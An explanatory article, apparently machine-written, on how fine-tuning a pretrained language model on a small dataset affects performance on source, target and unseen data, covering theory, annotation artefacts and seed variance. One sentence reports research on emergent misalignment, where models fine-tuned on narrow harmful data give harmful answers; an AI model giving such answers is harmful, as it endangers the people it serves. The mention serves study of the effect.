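# Fine-tuning a language model on a small dataset after a larger, different one: how well it generalises to unseen data

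## The two training stages and the three data distributions

Fine-tuning means training an already trained language model further on a new, usually much smaller dataset. Developers do it to teach a general model something it learned poorly in its first training, such as the vocabulary of clinical notes or the habit of answering in a fixed format. The small dataset normally differs in kind from the large one, and once the model is in use, people give it text that resembles neither. Good results on the small dataset do not show whether fine-tuning helped or hurt the model on this third kind of text.

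### Next-token prediction and fine-tuning

A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Grangier and Iter (2021), in *The Trade-offs of Domain Adaptation for Neural Language Models*, write the log-probability of a text y as a sum over its n tokens:

log P(y; θ) = Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁; θ)

Here θ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The loss is the average of −log P over all tokens, where P is the probability the model gives to the correct next token. The loss on a token is 0.69 if P is 0.5 and 3.0 if P is 0.05. Training goes through the text in batches, and after each one it moves the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate sets how far they move.

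Fine-tuning can keep this objective unchanged. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (Bethune, Grangier and colleagues, 2025) defines fine-tuning as minimising the same next-token loss on the new data, starting from the pretrained weights. This definition includes supervised fine-tuning (SFT), where the new data are example inputs paired with the outputs the model should give. In SFT, developers usually compute the loss only on the output tokens.

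The amount of data and the training settings change a lot between the two stages. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the settings for both stages of an openly documented model with 7 billion weights. The first stage used 5.93 trillion tokens in batches of about 4.2 million, or about 1.4 million steps, with a peak learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴. Two shorter stages, of 100 and 50 billion tokens, came next. SFT for the chat version then used 3.4 billion tokens in batches of 1 million for two epochs (full passes over the data). This took a few thousand steps, with a peak learning rate of 8 × 10⁻⁵, roughly a quarter of that in the first stage. For scarce data, the survey *Fine-tuning Large Language Models with Limited Data* (Szep, Rueckert and colleagues, 2024) gives typical learning rates of 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 5 × 10⁻⁵ and two or three epochs. With extremely little data, 20 or more epochs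 can help, provided that training stops once held-out results get worse.

A developer can also choose which weights to train. Full fine-tuning adjusts all of them. LoRA keeps the original weights fixed and replaces a weight matrix W with W + BA, where B and A are long, thin matrices learned in training. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million entries. At rank 16, a common setting, B and A together have 131,072, less than 1% as many. Szep and colleagues conclude that methods of this kind often match or beat full fine-tuning below 100,000 examples, and that full fine-tuning is better only with on the order of a million examples.

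There is no agreed threshold for a "small" dataset. The SFT set for the chat version of *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) has 2,153,716 examples, which is small only compared with the trillions of tokens the model was trained on before it. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, fine-tuned models of up to 32 billion parameters on 32, 64 or 128 labelled sentence pairs. *Learning from Generalization Patterns* (2025) used 300, 600 and 1,000 examples of tasks that include school mathematics, and studies of mathematical reasoning often use up to a few thousand worked solutions. Plain-text datasets are measured in tokens. Bethune and colleagues used 300,000 to 30 million, and the DatologyAI team's *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) used about 300 million per subject area, which was still few enough for a model with a billion parameters to overfit.

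### Source, target and unseen data

Here, a distribution is the process that produces the text, including who writes it, about what, and under what instructions. Source data are the large dataset used in the first training stage. Target data are the small dataset used in the second stage, and they come from a different distribution. Unseen data are a test dataset from a distribution that neither stage was meant to cover. The source data may still contain copies of the test set, because modern models are first trained on much of the public web. This is a problem for the cross-dataset tests discussed later.

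Unseen data here means data from a distribution the model has not trained on, and a test on such data is out-of-distribution. If a developer sets aside a tenth of the target data and never trains on it, a test on those examples is still in-distribution, because the model has trained on other examples from the same distribution.

Grangier and Iter compare four ways of using a large generic dataset and a small specific one: training on the large one, on the small one, on the large one and then the small one, or on both together. They ask which does best on the small dataset's distribution. Testing each model on source data and unseen data as well would answer the wider question of how well the fine-tuned model generalises. The numbers below are invented accuracies, in per cent, on held-out multiple-choice questions with four options, so guessing scores 25.

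| Model (invented results) | Source data | Target data | Unseen data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source only | 70 | 55 | 62 |
| Target only | 28 | 58 | 27 |
| Source, then target | 63 | 81 | 54 |
| Source and target mixed | 69 | 78 | 61 |

Fine-tuning raised the target score from 55 to 81 but lowered the unseen score from 62 to 54. A developer who checked only the target score would miss that drop. The target-only model learned almost nothing from the small dataset that works on unseen data, so nearly all of the fine-tuned model's 54 comes from the first stage. The mixed model scores 3 points lower on target data but keeps almost all of its performance elsewhere, so the loss on unseen data was not necessary for learning the target task.

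In published results, fine-tuning has both lowered and raised performance on data outside the fine-tuning set. In *TurtleAI* (2026), vision-language models fine-tuned to write drawing programs did clearly worse than their base versions on two sets of general coding problems. In *Small LLMs for Medical NLP* (2026), models with 1 to 1.7 billion weights fine-tuned on Italian medical tasks also improved on medical datasets outside that training, though by considerably less than on the datasets inside it. The comparison favoured the untuned models, which had four worked examples in the prompt while the tuned models had none.

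### Why a random split of the target data is not enough

To test a fine-tuned model, developers usually shuffle the target data, fine-tune on most of it and test on the rest. *Splytters* (2026), which presents a software library for harder splits, calls this random split the default protocol in the field. The split gives a sound estimate of performance on more data of the same kind, but not on different kinds of data, because both parts share the quirks introduced by the people and procedures that made the dataset.

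The best-studied example comes from natural language inference (NLI), in which a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the hypothesis is definitely true given the premise (entailment), might be true (neutral) or is definitely not true (contradiction). Most of the work uses two large datasets, SNLI and MNLI. SNLI takes its premises from image captions, and MNLI takes them from several genres of text. In both, paid crowd workers wrote one hypothesis of each kind for each premise they were shown.

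People who write thousands of such sentences find shortcuts, which leave traces called annotation artefacts. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) gives an example whose premise is about a woman selling bamboo sticks to two men on a loading dock. The entailed hypothesis replaces the woman and the men with "at least three people", the neutral one adds a purpose (she is providing for her family), and the contradiction contains "not". Across the data, words such as "outdoors" and "animal" go with entailment, "because" with neutral, and "nobody" and "sleeping" with contradiction. Some of these habits may come from the worked example in SNLI's instructions, whose entailed sentence was about animals outdoors.

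To measure them, Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple text classifier, which looks only at single words and word pairs, on the hypotheses alone. The task makes no sense without the premise, so a classifier should do no better than one that always gives the most frequent answer.

| Test set | Most frequent answer | Hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3% | 67.0% |
| MNLI, same genres as in training | 35.4% | 53.9% |
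| MNLI, other genres | 35.2% | 52.3% |

The artefacts are almost as useful in the last row, even though its texts come from genres absent from the training data. The new genres make this row look like an out-of-distribution test, but the artefacts remained because the crowd workers had followed the same procedure.

The scores of models that read both sentences suggest that they rely on the same cues. The best of three NLI models of the time scored 86.5% on the whole SNLI test set, but 93.4% on the examples that the hypothesis-only classifier got right and 72.7% on those it got wrong. Some of that gap may reflect examples that are harder for other reasons. Still, the random split had put easy examples in both the training and test sets, and the overall score did not show their effect.

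*Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) examined how far the habits belong to individual writers. It tested models on examples by people who had written none of the training data and compared the results with random splits of the same size. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than on the random splits for all five groups of new writers. On MNLI, where 380 people wrote 402,517 examples, it was lower for three groups, by at most 5 points, and slightly higher for two. Individual style therefore seems to matter little in MNLI. But all its writers followed the same procedure, so examples from held-out writers still share that procedure with the training data.

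Replacing the human writers with a language model does not remove the artefacts either. Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, gave three language models the instructions that the SNLI workers had received. A hypothesis-only classifier trained on GPT-4's sentences scored 96% on other GPT-4 sentences and 65% on SNLI, so much of what it had learned held only for the GPT-4 dataset. But 65% is still almost twice the chance rate, and a classifier trained on SNLI scored higher on GPT-4's sentences (88%) than on SNLI itself (72%). Some cues evidently come from the instructions, so a second dataset written to the same instructions is a weak test of generalisation, even if the writers are different.

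The problem also occurs outside NLI. *TruthfulQA* contains questions that invite common misconceptions, and its second version offers two answers to each. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) cites a result in which a fine-tuned model picked the right answer 83% of the time without seeing the questions. Such artefacts may be avoidable with care. *SEA-NLI* (2026), which presents a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, reports hypothesis-only scores of 21 to 29%, below the 33.3% expected from random guessing. However, that check used ready-made chat models, and a classifier trained on a dataset is best at revealing its artefacts.

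Random splits can also overestimate how well a model will do on new data even when the subject matter stays the same. In one task in *We Need to Talk About Random Splits* (2020), the language model BERT made 80% fewer errors than random guessing on a random split, but only 45% fewer on newly collected samples from the same domain. Deliberately harder splits give somewhat more realistic estimates, but the same study found that even these sometimes underestimate the error on new samples. To learn how a fine-tuned model does beyond its target data, researchers need a dataset that other people made in a different way. Some researchers also build test sets, such as HANS, in which superficial cues point to the wrong answer.

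### Overfitting, forgetting and failure to transfer

If a fine-tuned model gets a low score on unseen data, like the 54 in the invented table, the cause could be overfitting, forgetting or failure to transfer, and each needs a different remedy.

Overfitting shows in the target column as a score that worsens with further training. Bethune and colleagues fine-tuned models with 41 million to 1.27 billion weights and tracked the loss during training. The loss on the training examples fell towards zero as the models memorised them. In every configuration, the loss on held-out target data fell to a minimum and then rose. In *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, it began to rise after roughly five epochs. A single target score cannot show this, so the table needs scores from several checkpoints (saved copies of the model). If an earlier checkpoint had scored 85 on target data and the final one 81, the model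 would have overfitted.

Forgetting shows up in the source column. The model loses abilities it had before fine-tuning and does worse on unseen tasks that depend on them. This can happen without overfitting. When Bethune and colleagues fine-tuned without any source data in the mix, the loss on source data rose from the start, while the held-out target loss was still improving. Stopping at the checkpoint with the lowest held-out target loss therefore prevents overfitting, but the model may still have forgotten a good deal.

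Researchers sometimes count forgetting question by question. In *Synthesis by Design* (2025), a model's accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, fell from 46.2% to 39.7% after fine-tuning on other mathematical data. The model had solved 9.1% of the problems before fine-tuning but failed them afterwards, so it must have newly solved about 2.6%. The study attributes the drop to forgotten knowledge, but the fine-tuned model also wrote narrower answers, and a change in how a model answers can make it get a problem wrong even when it still has the knowledge.

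In a failure to transfer, the model keeps its source score and scores high on held-out target data, but its unseen score stays flat or falls. It has learned something that is true of the target data but not of the unseen data. For example, an NLI model that takes "not" as a sign of contradiction will do well on held-out SNLI examples. The cue doesn't help on a dataset whose writers used "not" equally often in all three kinds of hypothesis, and it lowers the score where entailed hypotheses often contain "not". Boglioni and colleagues report results consistent with this kind of failure. After fine-tuning on 128 SNLI examples, a 30-billion-weight model scored 96.1% on SNLI and 86.0% on MNLI, but 49.7% on PAWS, a set of sentence pairs with heavily overlapping words, where chance is 50%. These results don't rule out forgetting, because they include neither a source score nor the model's PAWS score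 before fine-tuning.

In the invented table, the source score fell by 7 points and the unseen score by 8, and the mixed model recovered nearly all of both losses, which suggests forgetting. If the source score had stayed at 70 while the unseen score dropped to 54, failure to transfer would be the better explanation. In real cases, both can happen at once. The source score also may not reveal forgetting if the test is too broad, because an average over general web text can hold steady while the model loses a narrow ability that the unseen task may need.

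## Theory: what a small dataset adds and what fitting it can spoil

Theorists have studied fine-tuning in models simple enough to solve on paper. Some of this work explains why a small target set helps more when the model has already learned from source data, and some explains how that set can damage what the model had learned. Grangier and Iter explain the benefit by analysing the loss on target data. The best-known account of the damage, *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022), also covers inputs outside the target distribution.

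### The three parts of the loss

Suppose a developer trains a model on a finite sample and then measures its loss on fresh text from the same distribution. Grangier and Iter divide that loss into three parts:

loss = entropy + approximation error + estimation error

The entropy is the loss of a perfect model, which gives every text its true probability. It is above zero because language is partly unpredictable. The approximation error is the extra loss that remains with the best weights the architecture allows. The estimation error is the further loss from choosing weights by their fit to a finite sample. In this classical account, a larger model has a lower approximation error but a higher estimation error for the same amount of data. More data lowers the estimation error.

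A developer who cares about the target distribution T can train on the small target set or on the large source set. The small set comes from the right distribution but leaves a large estimation error. The source set has plenty of examples, but they come from a different distribution D, and adding more of them never removes the mismatch. Grangier and Iter put a figure on what remains. With a large enough model and enough source data, the target loss of a model trained only on source data is, with high probability, at most

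H(T) + KL(T, D) + ε

H(T) is the entropy of the target distribution, and ε is a margin that can be as small as one likes. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly D predicts texts drawn from T:

KL(T, D) = Σ P_T(y) log [P_T(y) / P_D(y)]

The sum runs over all texts y. The divergence is zero if the distributions are identical, and it grows when texts that are common in the target are rare in the source. It would be infinite if the target included a text that the source could never produce, so the theorem assumes that the source gives every text a nonzero probability. The printed proof drops the minus signs from the loss, which makes its inequalities incorrect. For texts of bounded length, the result still holds, and the source model's loss approaches H(T) + KL(T, D) as the model becomes more accurate.

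By this reasoning, the better of two source datasets of ample size is the one with the smaller divergence from the target. A target set is large enough to do without source data roughly when its estimation error falls below KL(T, D). Neither rule is easy to apply to real text, because nobody knows the true probabilities.

### A language with two symbols

If every text in a language is a single symbol, A or B, the losses can be calculated by hand. Suppose the probability of A is 0.5 in the source data, 0.9 in the target data and 0.2 in the unseen data. The losses below are in nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

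A model that has learned the source distribution perfectly gives each symbol 0.5, so its target loss is 0.693. The lowest possible target loss is the target's entropy, 0.325. The difference, 0.368, is KL(T, D).

Now suppose that all five observations in the target set are A, which happens in 59% of such samples. A model fitted only to these observations gives A a probability of 1 and B a probability of 0, so its loss on any B is infinite. Suppose instead that the source model contributes two pseudo-counts (imaginary observations), one A and one B. The combined counts are then six As and one B, which give probabilities of 6/7 for A and 1/7 for B.

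| Model | P(A) | P(B) | Source loss | Target loss | Unseen loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Target only | 1 | 0 | infinite | infinite | infinite |
| Source, then target | 0.857 | 0.143 | 1.050 | 0.333 | 1.588 |
| Perfect model of the target | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.204 | 0.325 | 1.863 |

Five observations were useless alone, but together with the source model they brought the target loss to within 0.01 of its minimum and more than doubled the loss on unseen data. The perfect model of the target does even worse on unseen data, so overfitting does not explain the increase. In this example, more target data would raise the loss on unseen data further.

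The source model's pseudo-counts protect against badly misleading samples, but they do not help with every sample. If the five observations had been four As and one B (a 33% chance), the target-only model would have a target loss of 0.362, and adding the pseudo-counts would raise it to 0.428.

Giving the source model more weight reduces both effects. With ten pseudo-counts of each symbol, the five As move the probabilities only to 0.6 and 0.4. The target loss is then 0.551 and the unseen loss 0.835.

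### Why a short fine-tuning run stays close to the source model

Real fine-tuning has no pseudo-counts, but the starting weights play a similar part. Grangier and Iter describe fine-tuning as a form of regularisation, a general name for methods that stop a model from following its training data too closely. Each training step moves the weights by at most the learning rate λ times the size of the largest update, g_max. After n steps, therefore,

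‖θ_ft − θ_D‖ ≤ λ · n · g_max

where θ_D are the weights after the first stage, θ_ft are the fine-tuned weights, and the double bars denote ordinary straight-line distance. In the Olmo 3 settings given earlier, the peak learning rate times the number of steps is about 420 in the first stage and less than 1 in SFT. If the largest update is about the same size in both, SFT can move the weights only a tiny fraction as far.

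If the source loss varies smoothly with the weights, a model whose weights have changed only a little still has a source loss near its minimum. Further fine-tuning steps shift the model's fit from the source data towards the target data. A developer can therefore save checkpoints during a single run and compare many trade-offs between the two, whereas training on a weighted mixture of both datasets takes a new run for each weighting. Replay, which adds source-like data to the fine-tuning stage, is a more direct way to preserve source performance.

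By the same reasoning, the distance bound also limits the change in loss on unseen data, but it does not determine whether that loss rises or falls. It also gives the same limit for all movements of the same length. Kumar and colleagues showed that the direction matters, and that a model can perform poorly on unseen inputs even when fine-tuning starts from excellent weights and stops early.

### How fine-tuning distorts features

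Their analysis divides a network into two parts. The lower layers turn an input into features, a list of numbers that describe it. The last layer, called the head, turns the features into an answer. Developers adapting a network to a classification task usually replace the head with one that has random weights. Linear probing, unlike full fine-tuning, keeps the features fixed and trains only the head.

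Kumar and colleagues reduced this to a model with two linear layers:

f(x) = vᵀBx

The input x is a list of d numbers, the matrix B turns it into k features, and the head v combines these into one output. The analysis assumes that the same B and v are correct for both target and unseen inputs, and that the first stage has produced a B close to the correct one. It also assumes that the target inputs do not cover some directions of the input space, and that unseen inputs extend into those directions.

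Consider one training example with input x and correct answer y. A step of gradient descent, the standard training method, changes B in proportion to

(y − vᵀBx) · v xᵀ

Multiplying the expression by another input u shows what this does to the features of u. The result contains the product xᵀu. If u is at right angles to x, this product is zero, so the features of u stay exactly the same while those of x change. The same holds with many training examples if u is at right angles to all of them.

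Full fine-tuning adjusts the head and the features together, so the head comes to suit the changed features of the training inputs. The model then applies this head to the unchanged features of u, but the head no longer fits them. Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion.

The effect appears even with two input numbers and one feature. Suppose the correct answer is the sum of the two numbers, so the true weights are (1, 1), and the first stage has found the ideal feature, b = (1, 1)/√2, or about (0.707, 0.707). The model's overall weights are v times b, where the head v starts at 0. The target set has one example, with input (1, 0) and answer 1.

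Training only the head raises v until v × 0.707 = 1, which gives v = 1.414. The overall weights are then (1, 1), which are correct for every input, including those unlike the training example.

Full fine-tuning also changes b₁, the first component of b, because the training input has a non-zero first component. The second component of b stays at 0.707. With very small steps, v² and b₁² grow at the same rate, so b₁² − v² keeps its starting value of 0.5. Training ends when v × b₁ = 1. These two equations give b₁ = 1.132 and v = 0.884, and the overall weights are (1, 0.62).

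| Method | Head v | Feature b | Answer for (1, 0) | Answer for (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | – | – | 1 | 1 |
| Head only | 1.414 | (0.707, 0.707) | 1 | 1 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.884 | (1.132, 0.707) | 1 | 0.62 |
| Head first, then everything | 1.414 | (0.707, 0.707) | 1 | 1 |

All three methods fit the training example perfectly. Testing them on more target data would not distinguish them, because those data lie along the first axis and the methods differ only on inputs off that axis, such as (0, 1). Stopping full fine-tuning early would not help. Its answer for (0, 1) is always 0.707 × v, and v climbs steadily from 0 to 0.884 during training, so an earlier checkpoint would give an answer even further below 1.

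The last row of the table shows a method that Kumar and colleagues recommend, which is to train the head alone and then train the whole model from there. Once the head is right, the training error and the gradient are both zero, so the second step doesn't change the features.

Their general theorem gives a lower bound on the out-of-distribution error of full fine-tuning throughout training. The bound is higher when the head starts further from its correct value. It guarantees nothing if the pretrained features are poor, because errors in the features and errors from fine-tuning could then cancel out. The theorem also establishes error in only some directions outside the training data. The proof for training the head first assumes perfect pretrained features, in which case training the head alone would have been enough.

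If the pretrained features are slightly wrong, full fine-tuning can correct them, but training only a new head cannot. The theory therefore predicts that full fine-tuning will do better on target data and worse on data far from it.

### The image experiments of 2022

Kumar and colleagues tested the prediction on image classifiers. They fine-tuned models on six datasets and tested them on ten others with the same categories but different kinds of picture. For example, they tested models fine-tuned on sketches on photographs and paintings. Most of the models were ResNet-50s, a standard image architecture at the time.

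| Method | Target accuracy, mean of 6 | Out-of-distribution accuracy, mean of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Head only | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Head first, then everything | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Head-only training did better on eight of the ten out-of-distribution tests. Full fine-tuning did better on CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, which were designed as close copies of the target datasets. The average gap is larger than the typical one because three tests account for 60 of the 69 points that separate the two methods in total. The median gap is about 4.5 points. The training sets had from 20,000 to over a million images, so the result does not depend on having very little target data.

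Early stopping helped only slightly, as the theory predicts. Kumar and colleagues used the out-of-distribution test data to choose the checkpoint and learning rate for full fine-tuning, which a developer normally cannot do. Average accuracy on that data rose to 61.3%, still below the 67.1% for head-only training tuned in the same way.

Kumar and colleagues also measured how far the features moved. On a dataset of animal pictures, full fine-tuning shifted the features of target images by 0.0188 on average and those of out-of-distribution images by 0.0167. The theory correctly predicts that the target features move more, but in its extreme case the out-of-distribution features don't move at all, whereas in a real network they moved almost as much as the target features. When the researchers trained the head first, both shifts were about 18 times smaller.

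The ranking reversed when both methods started from an older model with weaker pretrained features. On the same animal dataset, full fine-tuning scored 71% on out-of-distribution data and head-only training scored 66%.

The theory assumes that during the first stage the model saw both target and out-of-distribution inputs, at least in unlabelled form, and learned features that suit both. The damage it describes is therefore close to forgetting, because the model had a useful feature and fine-tuning stopped it from using that feature properly. For data that neither stage covered, the model may never have learned good features, and in that case the theorem provides no guarantee.

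### Targets that need a new feature

Training the head first works in the example because the task required only the pretrained feature. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) studies targets that also require a feature the network did not learn in pretraining. The networks have two layers and use the ReLU non-linearity, which replaces negative values with zero. The correct answer is a sum of m + 1 features, of which the network already has m.

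A head trained alone cannot supply the missing feature, so it compensates by giving the known features the wrong weights. When full training begins, these weights have to change again and the features change with them, so training the head first only delays the distortion. Boursier and Flammarion prove that the network can keep its old features and learn the new one if the head learns much faster than the layer below. The number of target examples needed grows with the number of input dimensions but not with m. Learning all the features from scratch would need about m times as many.

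The simulation used 20 known features, one missing feature, 500 input dimensions and 4,000 target examples. Full fine-tuning overfitted and distorted the old features from the start. Training the head first did well for some epochs, then got worse and ended with about as much distortion as full fine-tuning. Making the head learn faster gave much better target results, as did penalising the distance between the hidden weights and their starting values, but both needed many more epochs. Every method except head-only training brought the training loss almost to zero, so those methods could not be told apart by training loss.

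The distance penalty directly enforces the closeness to the pretrained weights that Grangier and Iter attribute to a short run. Boursier and Flammarion found that it worked on the hidden layer but gave substantially worse results when applied to all the weights. It can also hinder fine-tuning when the old features need small corrections. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) proves that, in linear networks, holding the features near their pretrained values protects source performance but can harm performance on the target task. On the animal pictures, Kumar and colleagues found that training the head first beat both explicit regularisation and a higher learning rate for the head. The best remedy seems to depend on how much the target task needs beyond what the first stage provided.

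Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, treat this overlap as a variable. In their model, each input dimension has its own weight, the product of a hidden weight and an output weight. Many solutions can fit a small target set, but if the first stage left large hidden weights on the dimensions it used, fine-tuning tends to find a solution that uses them again. This helps when the target task relies on those dimensions and hurts when it relies on others. How strongly fine-tuning favours the dimensions already used depends on the size of the weights before the first stage, and most of all on their relative size in the two layers, but no single setting is best for all tasks.

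Boursier and Flammarion measure target loss. They also measure how much the old features are distorted, which is close to measuring source performance. Anguita and colleagues measure only target error. Neither analysis includes a third distribution.

### Does the account carry over to language models?

Feature distortion, as Kumar and colleagues describe it, begins with a wrong head, or output layer. But a language model fine-tuned to write text normally keeps the head from the first stage, which already turns features into sensible probabilities for the next token. The error that the theorem guarantees falls to zero as the starting head approaches the correct one.

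Full fine-tuning can still distort the features when it starts from the old head. In the two-number example, starting with the old head makes the overall weights (1, 1). If the new target answer for (1, 0) is 2, training only the head changes the weights to (2, 2), while full fine-tuning changes them to (2, 1.20), because again only part of the feature changes. Full fine-tuning therefore moves the answer for (0, 1) from 1 to 1.20, although no training example involved that direction. This change helps if the right answer there is now 2 and hurts if it is still 1.

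There is also evidence that SFT changes the features of large language models when no new head is added. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) found that SFT quickly adds highly specialised features, while reinforcement learning, which trains on rewards for the model's own answers, largely preserves the original ones.

*Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (Tomihari and Sato, 2024) extends the theory to language models that do get a new head. It uses a first-order approximation of training, in which the outputs change in proportion to changes in the weights. In this approximation, training the head first makes the features change less during later fine-tuning, for two reasons. The predictions are already close to correct, so the error that drives the changes is small. The head's weights have also grown much larger, so a slight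 change in the features is enough to change the output.

The experiments used RoBERTa, a language model related to BERT, with a new head for classifying sentiment as positive, negative or neutral. The target set had 3,000 Amazon reviews. The unseen sets were DynaSent, SemEval (posts from Twitter) and SST-5 (film reviews). The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over five random seeds, and how far the features of Amazon reviews moved on average.

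| Method | Feature movement | Amazon (target) | DynaSent (unseen) | SemEval (unseen) | SST-5 (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head only | 0 | 83.0 | 42.7 | 50.0 | 56.8 |
| Full fine-tuning | 19.4 | 88.7 | 44.3 | 52.2 | 72.5 |
| Head first, then everything | 2.3 | 88.9 | 45.4 | 52.0 | 73.8 |
| LoRA | 11.6 | 86.1 | 46.7 | 55.3 | 72.9 |
| Head first, then LoRA | 2.2 | 88.2 | 43.4 | 48.8 | 72.3 |

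Head-only training did worse than full fine-tuning on all three unseen sets, whereas it did better on average in the image experiments. On SST-5 it was almost 16 points behind. This is probably because RoBERTa's original features did not separate sentiment well enough, which would put the experiment outside the theory's conditions, as with the older image model. Head-only training also had the lowest target accuracy.

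Tomihari and Sato conclude that training the head first makes the model more robust than full fine-tuning does, but their scores on unseen data give this little support. Training the head first changed those scores by +1.1, −0.2 and +1.3 points relative to full fine-tuning, with standard deviations across seeds of 0.8 to 2.7 points, even though it moved the features about eight times less. The LoRA results are also evidence against a simple link between feature movement and unseen accuracy. LoRA alone beat full fine-tuning on all three unseen sets, by 0.4 to 3.1 points. LoRA after head-only training moved the features far less than LoRA alone and did worse on all three. Preserving features does not seem to be enough if those features do not suit the unseen data.

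For models that keep their output layer, *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* is closer to practice.

*A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2022) covers models that classify a text by filling in a missing word, such as "great" or "terrible", so they need no new classification head. In one set of tests on film reviews, with 16 training examples per class, ordinary fine-tuning reached 88.3%, up from 79.0% before fine-tuning. A linearised model, which keeps only the first-order effect of changing the weights, reached 87.5%. These scores are for the target task. The linear approximation was poor with some minimal prompts.

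Where the linear approximation holds, fine-tuning changes the model's output for any input, including unseen ones, by a weighted sum over the training examples. Each example's weight reflects how similarly the outputs for the input and the example depend on the model's parameters. The output therefore hardly changes for an input that resembles none of the examples in this sense. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports a similar pattern in language models fine-tuned on narrow harmful data, which were less likely to give a harmful answer the further a prompt's internal representation lay from those of the training prompts.

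### Whether a given unseen dataset gains or loses

A developer cannot use any of these theories to predict whether fine-tuning will help or hurt on a particular unseen dataset. In the two-symbol language, the unseen loss rose because B was common in the unseen data. If A had instead had a probability of 0.8 there, the same fine-tuning would have lowered the loss from 0.693 to 0.513. Fine-tuning lowers the unseen loss in this example when the probability of A in the unseen data is above about 0.70.

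Grangier and Iter's reasoning extends to a general condition for when fine-tuning helps on unseen data. Let U be the unseen distribution, D the source and T the target. On U, a perfect model of the source has a loss of H(U) + KL(U, D), and a perfect model of the target has a loss of H(U) + KL(U, T). Going all the way from the first model to the second therefore lowers this loss only if KL(U, T) is smaller than KL(U, D). Computing these divergences requires the probabilities of unseen texts, but a developer who has a sample of such texts can instead measure the loss on it before and after fine-tuning.

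The two-number example also has a break-even point. For the input (0, 1), full fine-tuning from a zero head gave 0.62 and head-only training gave 1, so head-only training is better if the right answer is above 0.81, and full fine-tuning is better if it is below. The only training example, (1, 0), gives no information about which is true. *Theory on Attention Dynamics for Out-of-Distribution In-Context Learning* (2026) similarly finds that fine-tuning a one-layer transformer (a small version of the architecture behind language models) on a new domain can lower or raise its performance on the original one, depending on how the features of the two domains are correlated.

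Even complete knowledge of all three distributions might not be enough to predict how well a fine-tuned model will generalise, because models trained on identical data can learn different features. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) trained 278 small transformers on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. Each city appeared only as an arbitrary code, so the models could learn the geography only from the statements. The models differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the data, and their final source losses were within 5% of one another.

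Yang and Park then fine-tuned every model to give the angle between two lines, each joining a pair of cities. In the target data, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. The unseen test combined cities from both groups. The median model scored 89% on held-out target examples, but accuracy on the unseen test ranged from 7% to 50%. Models that failed on the unseen test fitted the target task as well as those that did better, and a low source loss did not identify the best models.

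To test whether the features were responsible, Yang and Park gave some models the cities' true coordinates during both stages. In this separate version of the experiment, accuracy on unseen data rose from 17% to 90%. When they shuffled the coordinates among the cities, the models still learned the target task, but accuracy on unseen data stayed at 17%.

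## Repeated runs: how much results vary with the random seed

Yang and Park's models differed in their first training stage. A more common experiment repeats only the fine-tuning, using the same trained model and target data each time but changing the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training. For a classifier, these elements are the starting weights of the new head, the order of the examples and usually dropout, which switches off random parts of the network at each step. Any difference between the finished models comes from chance. If the models perform similarly on target data but differently on unseen data, the target data did not determine how the model handles unseen inputs, and a developer with a single run cannot know whether it produced a model that does well or poorly on them.

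### One hundred models with nearly the same test score

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times, for three epochs each. Only the head's starting weights and the order of the examples differed between runs. On held-out MNLI examples, the models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and pairs of models gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples on average.

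The unseen test was HANS, a set of NLI sentence pairs that targets shortcuts. One shortcut is to call a hypothesis entailed whenever all its words appear in the premise. It fails on this pair:

- Premise: The doctor visited the lawyer.
- Hypothesis: The lawyer visited the doctor.

The other two shortcuts are to accept any hypothesis that is an unbroken stretch of the premise, and to accept any that is a complete grammatical part of it. HANS has two answers, entailed and not entailed, so guessing scores 50%. For each shortcut, it includes pairs where the shortcut gives the right answer and pairs where it gives the wrong one. A model that always follows the shortcuts scores 100% on the first kind and 0% on the second.

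Every model scored at least 93% on each of the three groups when the shortcuts gave the right answer. The table shows the accuracy of the 100 models on pairs where word overlap gives the wrong answer.

| Type of pair | Lowest | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Premise with a prepositional phrase | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| Premise with a relative clause | 9% | 33% | 67% |
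| Premise with two nouns joined by "and" | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| Passive premise | 0% | 1% | 4% |

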